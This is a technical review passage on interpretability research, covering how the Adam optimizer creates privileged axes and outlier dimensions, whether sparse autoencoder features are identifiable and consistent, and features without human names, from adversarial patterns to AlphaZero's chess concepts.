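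Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If we rotate the axes used to describe the weights, the gradient and the step rotate with them. Undoing the rotation then gives the same weights we would have reached without it.

Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and changes the weight by

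−η × m / √v

where η sets the step size. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting both averages at zero, m is the gradient itself and v is its square, so every weight with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly η.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, while Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (4.95, 0.71). Adam again changes both coordinates equally, but this step is (0, 1.41) on the original axes, so only the second weight changes. Adam can therefore produce a different network from the same error, depending on which axes we use.

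*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies models whose weight matrix is a product of two smaller matrices, which can be rotated together without changing the product. It finds that gradient descent, with or without momentum, respects this symmetry, as do the newer algorithms Muon and Shampoo, but Adam and the related algorithm RMSProp do not.

A lack of symmetry allows outliers to form on particular axes, but it doesn't explain how they form. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have moved a few weights much further than others. Nobody seems to have worked out the steps between the lack of symmetry and the outliers.

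### Training without Adam

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the lack of outliers was not due to shorter training or a worse model. They call the result conclusive, which seems fair for this model, though it is a very small one.

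Kaul and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, uses Adam to compute a step from the rotated gradient, and rotates that step back. It therefore scales steps separately along random directions instead of the axes of the stored weights. All the models in the table use the modified softmax. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

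| Training algorithm | Normalisation gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for the whole vector | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One for the whole vector | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times longer | One for the whole vector | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, 8 times longer | One for the whole vector | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for the whole vector | 3.0 | 26.8 |
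| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The first five rows support the view that Adam causes the outliers. OrthoAdam is particularly good evidence because it removes them while learning about as well as Adam. In the last row, however, the outliers came back even under OrthoAdam when the model had one gain per coordinate, which is the usual design. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can form without these gains, but had not ruled out that the gains also cause them. Adam and the per-coordinate gains may each be enough to produce outliers.

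This doesn't contradict the symmetry test, which covers only what a finished model computes. During training, the gains are separate weights with one gradient per coordinate. A rotated stream would have no corresponding set of gains, so training isn't symmetric under rotation, even with gradient descent.

Kaul and colleagues found that removing the outliers made a model easier to compress. They trained a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters using both OrthoAdam and the modified softmax. Storing its weights in four bits raised its perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, compared with a rise from 13.4 to 3,578 for the ordinary version.

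The random rotations in OrthoAdam did not make learning noticeably worse, but *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the space of weights. It also reports that some structured rotations preserve Adam's performance or even improve it. How much a rotation harms training probably depends on which weights it mixes together.

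Changing the training algorithm late in training may not remove outliers. Caples and Neuhaus guessed that outliers would remain after a switch from Adam to gradient descent, because gradient descent treats all directions alike and so wouldn't tend to remove outliers that already exist. Similarly, Chavan and colleagues found that large outliers remained when they used Muon to fine-tune SigLIP 2, an image model originally trained with a version of Adam. However, they measured these outliers inside an MLP layer, where the axes are special anyway. The experiment also doesn't show what happens if a model is trained with Muon from the start.

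### Matching axes between models

We can't infer from a few huge coordinates whether the other axes of the residual stream are special. De Varda and colleagues (2026) tested this by checking whether separately trained models have similar axes. They used 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which are not transformers.

The researchers run two models on the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate of the second model, they use some of the sentences to find the coordinate of the first that correlates with it most strongly, then measure the pair's correlation on held-out sentences. The alignment score is the average of these held-out correlations over all coordinates of the second model. The researchers then rotate the first model's axes in ten steps, from no rotation to a completely random one, and match the coordinates again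 at each step. Rotation preserves the distances between sentence representations, so the score should stay the same if the original axes were arbitrary.

The correlation fell in all 12 pairs of models, from an average of 0.27 with the native axes to 0.25 after a full rotation. The average drop was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. The drop was small, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a coordinate and one of 0.25 accounts for about 6%. Rotated axes do nearly as well because the models represent much of the same information and because, among hundreds of axes, one will usually correlate somewhat with any given target.

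Two copies of one Pythia model with different starting weights matched slightly better, at 0.30, but rotation reduced their score by a similar amount. So the effect doesn't depend on the models having the same design.

Outlier dimensions could distort this test, because rotating the axes distributes a huge coordinate across all of them and may hide weaker signals. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, whose activations were often enormous. They also rescaled every coordinate to the same spread, which should limit the problem if they did so before rotating the axes.

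They applied the same method to brain scans of nine people reading the sentences, matching each small region of the brain's language areas to one coordinate. The correlations were very low, at 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, and rotation reduced them to 0.054 and 0.052. Low values are unsurprising because the same region's responses to the same sentences in different sessions correlated at only about 0.1. In both experiments, all 12 models matched the brain data better with their native axes than with rotated ones.

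Finally, they matched single coordinates to properties that linguists and psychologists have labelled:

| Property | Drop after random rotation | Models with a drop | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct categories ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
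| Ratings of how people perceive what a word names | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings of a word's emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

For the last column, De Varda and colleagues trained a rotation to maximize the score, then tested it on new examples. The rotation beat the native axes for every model and target, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

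The best rotation is a demanding standard, though. The properties come to only 23 labels or ratings in total, and the models have hundreds or thousands of axes, so a single rotation can do well on every property at once by pointing just 23 axes in useful directions, much as a probe would. The result shows that this information mostly doesn't lie along single native axes, but not that the network uses the rotated directions or would be better described in the rotated basis.

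The native axes also allow sparser readouts. De Varda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of coordinates to predict each property, and in every model the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates with the native axes than with random ones. They suggest that this could reduce interference, but they did not test it. They also fitted these sums themselves, so the model's later layers may not read the property in the same way.

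### When the effect appears

The effect grows during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models of five sizes at 29 points in training. Before training, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end, the advantage was 0.014, and most of the increase came after the first 60 billion tokens. The overall match between the models rose and fell over the same period, so the growing advantage doesn't simply reflect models becoming more alike.

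Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts matching neurons in MLP layers but no matching axes in the stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam might make the axes match too. Adam scales the step for each outgoing weight of an MLP neuron separately, so a coordinate of the stream might come to depend on just a few neurons. If those neurons have counterparts in other models, the coordinate would have one too. This is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with different algorithms. The experiments on outliers can't settle it either, because they concern a few extreme coordinates and this effect is an average over all coordinates.

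### Vision networks and sensory cortex

The matching method comes from *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to the brain and to networks for vision and hearing. De Varda and colleagues report that in the 2026 journal article by Khosla's group, the native axes of sensory cortex and vision networks also matched better than rotated ones, and came much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brain's favoured axes are consistent across people and include selective responses to faces, places and food.

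De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same units to represent grammar, word meaning and much else at once, which would favour mixed selectivity over one property per axis. A simpler possible explanation is the difference in architecture. The vision networks in the comparison are convolutional, and such networks usually apply a function like ReLU to each unit, whereas the language-model results come from the residual stream. Applying the same test to the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the effects of language and architecture.

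Architecture may not be decisive in vision either. Robinson (2025) reports that whether networks develop specialised units like those in the brain depends on properties of their training and not strictly on their architecture.

### Special does not mean meaningful

The outlier dimensions are the most obviously special axes in the residual stream, but it is unclear whether they represent anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are by-products of training that correspond to no meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input. However, Puccetti and colleagues found that their size can vary between common and rare words. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features line up with outlier coordinates, but give no details. BERT performs badly without its outliers, but this could be because later layers have adapted to a large, nearly constant value,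 even if that value carries no information.

De Varda and colleagues point out that the other axes can be special without being monosemantic. An axis might track a word's emotional tone slightly better than a random direction does and still respond mostly to other things. Labeling single axes would therefore work a little better than labeling random directions, but would miss most of what can be found by fitting a direction.

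## Whether activations determine a single sparse feature basis

An SAE chooses its directions to fit the activation vectors, whatever the network's own axes are. But if another set of directions fits the same vectors equally well, the activations alone can't show which set belongs to the network. Statisticians call something identifiable if perfect data would leave only one possible answer. For dictionaries, answers that differ only in the order or scale of the entries count as the same. ("Feature" here has its sparse-code meaning, an entry in such a dictionary.)

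Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example in which two different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations perfectly. Suppose a layer represents pictures of a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. Each colour and each shape has its own unit vector, all six are orthogonal, and the activation vector for a blue square is "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with these six entries reconstructs each activation using two coefficients of 1, while a dictionary with nine entries, one per combination, needs only a single coefficient of 1.41. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours the nine-entry dictionary because its coefficients sum to 1.41 rather than 2.

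Even if we require six entries, the answer isn't unique. We can add any vector t to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing the sum of any colour and shape.

To find out whether activations determine the features, we need to ask whether each vector has only one sparse code in a given dictionary, whether a different dictionary would do equally well, and whether training finds the right dictionary if there is one.

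### One code for each vector

Suppose we already know the dictionary. An activation vector has two sparse codes if two different small sets of entries can add up to it. This can't happen if the entries are far enough from parallel. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two of its directions. By a classic result, codes with at most K active entries are unique if

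μ < 1/(2K − 1)

To see why, suppose two different codes of this kind give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2K entries that sums to zero. We can scale this combination so that its largest coefficient in magnitude is 1. The dot product of that entry's direction with the sum is then 1 plus at most 2K − 1 other terms, each at most μ in magnitude. Because the sum is zero, these terms must cancel the 1, which is impossible if (2K − 1)μ is less than 1.

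The condition is hard to meet. A coherence of 0.2 guarantees unique codes only up to K = 2, because K = 3 requires a coherence below 0.2. When m directions share n dimensions and m > n, the Welch bound limits how low the coherence can be, to at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). One published SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, which gives a minimum of 0.019, so even the best possible arrangement guarantees unique codes only up to K = 26. Learned dictionaries can have much higher coherence. Zhang and Wang found distinct features with nearly identical directions, and a single pair with a dot product of 1/3 or more reduces the guarantee to K = 1.

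However, codes can be unique even when the coherence condition fails, because the condition covers the worst case. A single pair of similar directions sets the coherence, even if the two are never active together. The proof also allows negative coefficients, which an ordinary ReLU SAE doesn't have. For example, three directions A, B and C spaced evenly around a plane have a coherence of 0.5, so the guarantee only covers codes with one nonzero entry (K = 1). Two-entry codes are ambiguous if coefficients can be negative, since A + B = −C. With nonnegative coefficients, each vector has only one code with at most two entries, because it lies either along one direction or between two neighbouring ones.

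With random directions, codes can also be unique with many more active entries than the coherence guarantee allows. With probability one, any 2,304 random directions in 2,304 dimensions are linearly independent, so in principle codes with up to 1,152 active entries are unique. Such a code might be impossible to find in practice, or might change completely after a tiny error. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) cites a more practical result, that accurate recovery is possible if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times K × log(m/K). Doubling K then requires at most twice as many dimensions, compared with about four times as many under the coherence guarantee.

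### One dictionary for all the vectors

Hillar and Sommer also study the harder case where the dictionary is unknown. They assume that every vector is an exact sum of at most K entries from a dictionary that gives unique codes. They prove that, with enough varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces each sample with at most K entries must match the original, up to the order and scale of its entries.

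If only one entry is active in each sample (K = 1), all the samples lie on a few lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one dictionary element. If two are active (K = 2), the samples lie on planes. Samples containing elements A and B lie on one plane, samples containing A and C lie on another, and the two planes meet along the direction of A.

This also explains why the coloured shapes have more than one equally sparse basis. Because colour and shape always have the same strength, the blue squares all lie at one point instead of filling a plane. If the strengths varied independently, shifting the six directions by t would change the number of active entries.

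The theorem has two limitations for SAEs. It compares only dictionaries with the same number of entries and the same limit K, and it gives no way to tell whether we chose these correctly. It also requires many samples. In one version, K + 1 random samples for each possible set of K entries are enough. For 16,384 entries, that is about 400 million samples if K = 2 and 2.9 trillion if K = 3, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. The theorem's sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeeded with fewer samples and with slightly inaccurate ones.

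They leave open whether training finds the dictionary. Training can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, and an SAE's encoder may be too simple to compute the best code. In the triangle, the only code for A + B without negative coefficients gives each feature a strength of 1, but the simple ReLU readout gives each 0.5. No other choice of weights and constant would let a single ReLU unit output the exact strength of A for A alone, A + B and A + C, and still output zero for B alone.

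Bricken and colleagues chose a weak method partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the network itself can't access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is so hard in general that the network certainly isn't doing it. Their concern is reasonable, and it means that even a unique sparse code might not describe what the network uses.

### Uniqueness from other assumptions

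Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older statistical method for finding hidden directions that relies on independence instead of sparsity. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent quantities, at most one of which is normally distributed.

Suppose two independent features each have the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the data points are the four corners of a square. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the corners are at (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The new coordinates aren't independent, because exactly one of them is zero at each corner, so ICA would not select these axes. If both features instead had normal distributions with the same spread, the data would form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and no method could recover the original axes.

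Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general impossibility result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If we assume only that the hidden factors are independent, and allow them to produce the data in any non-linear way, infinitely many other sets of factors explain the data equally well. Each factor in these other sets can be a mixture of all the original ones. No amount of unlabelled data can single out the original set, so any method that recovers it must rely on further assumptions about the data or the model.

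| Approach | What it assumes | Is the answer unique? |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | Linear mixing; independent features, at most one of them normally distributed | Yes, for no more features than dimensions |
| Sparse dictionary | Linear mixing; few active features in varied combinations; known dictionary size and K | Yes, even for more features than dimensions |
| Disentanglement without further assumptions | Independent factors | No |

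Features in a language model don't clearly satisfy any of these assumptions. The features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are far from independent, since a token is rarely both, and nobody knows how many features are active on a token. The theorems give conditions that would make a dictionary unique, but researchers have to use trained SAEs to find out how closely real activations meet them.

### Splitting and absorption

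The entries in an SAE's dictionary keep changing as the dictionary grows, whereas large enough SAEs should settle on the same entries if activations had one correct dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64 text split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. It would be harmless if larger dictionaries only divided features into more precise parts, but they can also change what their general entries respond to.

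Chanin and colleagues (2024) described one such change, feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a network represents the word "short" as the sum of two orthogonal directions, one for "starts with S" and one for everything else about the word. With separate entries, the coefficients add up to 2. An entry that points halfway between the two directions needs one coefficient of 1.41, which reduces the sparsity penalty. The entry for "starts with S" then doesn't activate on "short" but still activates on other words that start with S. Its strongest examples would look like those of a perfect S detector, so finding the gap would require checking words that *should* activate it.

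### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues systematically tested how dictionaries change with size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). For their main tests, they trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by inserting entries from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one, one at a time, a method it calls stitching. If an entry adds information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already covers that information, the reconstruction gets worse because the information is added twice. For example, if the smaller SAE already reconstructs a vector perfectly from one entry, adding a copy of that entry doubles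 the reconstruction's length.

Entries whose direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every entry in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so Leask and colleagues counted them as novel. They added these entries to the smaller dictionary, then replaced its remaining entries with the similar ones from the larger dictionary. This took them in steps from 768 to 12,288 entries, and on average the reconstruction improved at each step. The smaller SAEs had therefore missed some information altogether, as well as describing some things too coarsely.

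This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, though a large enough one might still be complete. The swapped entries are a stronger objection to a canonical set, because some of them resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" entry would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To investigate these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction as a sum of a few others. For instance, it splits a direction for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These component directions often resemble the dictionary directions of a smaller SAE.

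The result shows that entries in large dictionaries are often not geometrically atomic, but it doesn't show that the parts are better units. A network might compute with "Einstein" as a whole, for example to recall his birthday, and also use the part he shares with other scientists. We would have to examine how later layers use the vector to decide between these descriptions. A meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity settings, so it has the same uniqueness problem as the SAE it decomposes.

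Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set of units, and they are unsure whether such a set exists. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

Zhang and Wang do assume that each layer has an ideal number of concepts. With too few entries, a dictionary has to omit concepts or combine them, and with too many it has unused or duplicate entries. This describes the symptoms well, but nobody knows the ideal number, and if it depends on how finely we divide concepts, it isn't a property of the activations. (Whether an entry can have a single meaning then depends on the same choice.)

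Making SAEs sparser may not make their features more basic either. Zhang and Wang compared SAEs for GPT-2 small in 18 combinations of size and design. In 17 of them, sparser SAEs concentrated more of their activation in a few dominant features. They ask whether requiring more sparsity divides features more finely or mostly suppresses the weaker ones.

### Different random seeds

Changing the dictionary size changes the problem that an SAE solves, so it is not surprising that the features differ. A fairer test changes only the random starting weights, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) did in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Two SAEs with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete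 list of what the model uses.

This is strong evidence that one SAE doesn't reveal *the* features of a layer, but weaker evidence that the layer has no definitive set of features. If the layer had 440,000 equally useful features and each SAE found a random 131,000 of them, about 30% of the features from one run would also appear in the other. The runs could also have stopped at different imperfect solutions, even if the best solution is unique.

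Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should treat agreement between training runs as a goal. To measure agreement, they pair each direction from one run with its best available counterpart from another and average the pairs' cosine similarities. With suitable design choices, SAEs trained on language-model activations reached an average of 0.80.

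That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Paulo and Belrose's. If 30% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.73, the average would be 0.80, though most directions would have no close match. But consistency depends on how researchers train SAEs, so a low figure for one design partly reflects that design. High consistency wouldn't by itself show that the activations determine a single feature basis, because every run might learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square" simply because that lowers the sparsity penalty.

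### Reasons to expect a recoverable structure

In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect better results. They combine results from identifiability theory and sparse recovery theory. The first implies that networks trained to classify recover the hidden features of their data up to linear mixing, and the second implies that sparse coding can undo this mixing. They then use tests with people to check whether the recovered features correspond to human concepts.

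An example from Hillar and Sommer shows how sparse coding can undo such mixing. Researchers compressed small patches of photographs to half their size with a random matrix, then learned a dictionary from the compressed patches. The dictionary's entries looked like noise, but their coefficients still corresponded to the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs. A dictionary can therefore give the right coefficients even if its entries look meaningless.

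Predicting the next token is a kind of classification, so the argument might extend to language models. If it does, it would explain why their activations have a linear structure. But the sparse-coding step requires that few features are active at once and that their combinations vary enough, so researchers would still need to check those conditions in a real network.

### Representational atoms

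In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) claim that a new kind of SAE can identify a network's basic units. They call a set of directions "atoms" if every activation vector is a sum of at most K of them and the dot product between any two is at most a small number ε.

They use a modified dot product, dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dⱼ, where the columns of D are the atoms. They chose it because, unlike ordinary angles, it doesn't change if we multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and undo this in the next step, as in the symmetry test.

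Hu and colleagues prove that, with this product, the coherence condition gives unique codes, as in the ordinary case. Their main theorem concerns an SAE whose units output zero unless their input is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. They set its decoder to the atoms and its encoder to the matching dot products, and show that suitable thresholds select the right atoms for every vector.

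The theorem shows that if atoms exist, some SAE can represent them, but not that training would find this SAE or that no other dictionary would do equally well. It also requires the active atoms to have similar strengths. If ten are active, all positive and with strengths between 1 and 3, ε must be below 1/57, or about 0.018. The paper's SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 221,000 directions in 2,304 dimensions. For these numbers, the Welch bound puts ε at 0.021 or higher, so no dictionary of that size could meet this condition.

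The proof has two smaller problems. It shows that the right atoms are active with the right signs, but not that the reconstruction is exact, as stated in the theorem. If two active atoms each have a strength of 1 and their dot product is 0.1, the encoder gives 1.1 for each, and the thresholds don't correct this. The proof also assumes that each atom's product with itself is 1. By the paper's formula, these products average the number of dimensions divided by the number of atoms, which is about 0.01 for this SAE. Rescaling could probably fix that.

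The experiments cover eight combinations of model and data, including language models and image generators. Hu and colleagues measure fidelity, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reconstructs, and what they call stability. Stability is the largest fraction q for which the coherence condition holds after excluding the fraction 1 − q of direction pairs that are most similar and the fraction 1 − q of inputs with the most active entries. It does not measure agreement between training runs.

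Their SAE had the highest average on both measures in all eight settings, and its stability was always above 98%. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, it reached 97% fidelity and 99.8% stability, compared with 89% and 39% for a TopK SAE, which keeps the 50 largest values per token. But 221,000 directions form 24 billion pairs, so 99.8% still leaves out about 54 million of the most similar pairs, and the uniqueness theorem has no such exceptions.

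Stability also depends heavily on how many entries are active. Dot products between random directions in n dimensions are roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so we can calculate what a dictionary of random directions would score:

| Model | Active entries per token | Stability of TopK SAE | Stability of random directions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 50 | 39% | 37% |
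| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 85% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 49% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 93% | 88% |

The learned dictionaries score only slightly higher than random ones, and most of the difference between rows comes from the number of active entries and the number of dimensions. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would reach 99.8% if almost every token had at most eight active entries, so a high stability score is mainly evidence that the code is very sparse.

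Hu and colleagues also report that SAEs with higher stability scores had atoms with more consistent meanings, though single atoms rarely matched whole human concepts. The rank correlation was 0.71 across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE design, but it could just reflect the fact that sparser codes are easier to interpret. Two SAEs could both have nearly perfect stability scores without sharing any atoms, so the scores can't replace a comparison of training runs such as Paulo and Belrose's.

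## Features that have no human name

Most of the features described so far had labels such as "Arabic script" or "Einstein". But training rewards a network for good predictions and an SAE for sparse, accurate reconstructions, and neither goal requires units that people have words for. A feature can lack a human name for several reasons:

- People could name it, but nobody has. Ordinary words are enough to describe the Pythia feature that fires on numbers in European street addresses, but someone had to look at it first.
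- It needs a new term. Olah and colleagues coined "high-low frequency detector" for neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. The pattern is easy to see once someone has pointed it out.
- Only a formula or a long list describes it.
- People could not learn to recognise it, however many examples they saw.

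Only the last of these would put a feature permanently out of reach, and it is also the hardest to demonstrate.

### Patterns that people can't see

The best-known candidates for unlearnable features come from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In one famous case, a change too small for people to notice made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first mostly treated such mistakes as flaws in the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations often act on patterns that do predict the right label.

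*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, the broad definition that *Toy Models* rejected. If the two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1, f is useful when the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every input.

A feature that sums weak evidence from many pixels can be useful without being robust. Suppose f multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 and adds the results, and the pixels average 0.005 in one class (y = 1) and −0.005 in the other (y = −1). The average of y × f(x) is then 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5. If an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.02 toward the other class, f changes by 2 and the average falls to −1.5.

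To test whether networks learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a trained network would assign it to some other class, then relabelled it with that class. A person would see an ordinary dog with the wrong label, "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
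|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", the visible content teaches a network to call dogs cats, which makes it worse on normal images. The network can only do well on those images by learning something else that the alterations added. This doesn't explain all adversarial examples, since Nakkiran constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful.

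People might be able to learn these patterns. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed the labels machines had given to adversarial images, and did well above chance for most of them. However, many of those images were visible nonsense patterns rather than faintly altered photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns tied to visible, meaningful ones, and so may be easier to interpret than they look.

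Buckner also asks whether a useful pattern is a real property of what the image shows. A lens flare helps predict where the light sources are, but the camera produces it. But some birds' plumage has colour contrasts that other birds easily see and we can't, and we would call those contrasts real. He suggests finding out which design choices produce each kind of feature, checking whether very different methods find the same features, and testing whether those features support successful interventions.

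The evidence is mixed on how general these patterns are. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also the most easily fooled by alterations designed for the original network, which suggests that different architectures learn similar patterns. But they trained all of these networks to classify. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tried other kinds of training, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and found the patterns much less useful. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts that mainly help networks trained on labels.

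People may be able to describe a pattern they can't see. The 10,000-pixel feature has a one-line formula, and an instrument can measure colours we can't see.

### Addition by trigonometry

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found features of this mathematical kind in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. The network learned to represent each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k. It then combined them according to the identity

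cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gave each possible answer c a score that depends on the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the different values of k. Every term is 1 when c is correct.

The network needs more than one value of k because each value alone gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. With k = 1, an answer that is off by 1 scores 0.998. With k = 40, that answer scores −0.61, but an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.994. Adding the two scores separates both wrong answers from the correct one, which scores a total of 2.

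A researcher who looked only at examples would probably miss this. A unit that computes cos(w(a + b)) with k = 40 has its highest values when the sum is 0, 48, 65, 17 or 96. The formula describes the unit simply and exactly, but the list looks arbitrary, and someone who saw only the list might reasonably call the unit polysemantic. Nanda and colleagues supported their description with ablations. Removing the frequencies that the network used ruined its performance, while removing the others did not.

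The mathematics was centuries old, so describing the network required recognising a known idea in an unexpected place. Such recognition can also be mistaken, because a formula can fit a network's activations well without describing how it computes. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used one branch of group theory to explain how networks combine permutations. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on the same kind of task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and proposed a different algorithm.

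### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, so its concepts need not match human ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people might not have by searching for directions in its activations that separate the line of play it chose from the worse lines it considered. They kept a direction only if it met two conditions. Positions illustrating it could teach another network to choose similar moves in new positions, and it was easier to build from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

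Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in the same positions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse without learning anything, all four would have improved one time in 16. The result is encouraging, but practice or slightly easier puzzles could also explain some of the improvement.

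The players learned from examples, without being given a name or definition for any concept. If they did acquire the concepts, these were new to people but learnable. The method can't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn, because the researchers discarded directions that they couldn't teach even to another network.

### Comparing features with human concepts

Another approach is to start from a list of human concepts and count how many a network has. In *Representational Atoms*, Hu and colleagues used HowNet, a dictionary in which experts describe words and phrases with basic units of meaning called sememes. For each of 2,135 sememes, such as "morning" and "district", they listed the entries that HowNet assigns to it. They also trained SAEs on every layer of three language models and listed the entries that activate each SAE direction. They then compared the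 lists using F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Model | F1 of best single direction | F1 of best combination found | Directions in combination (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

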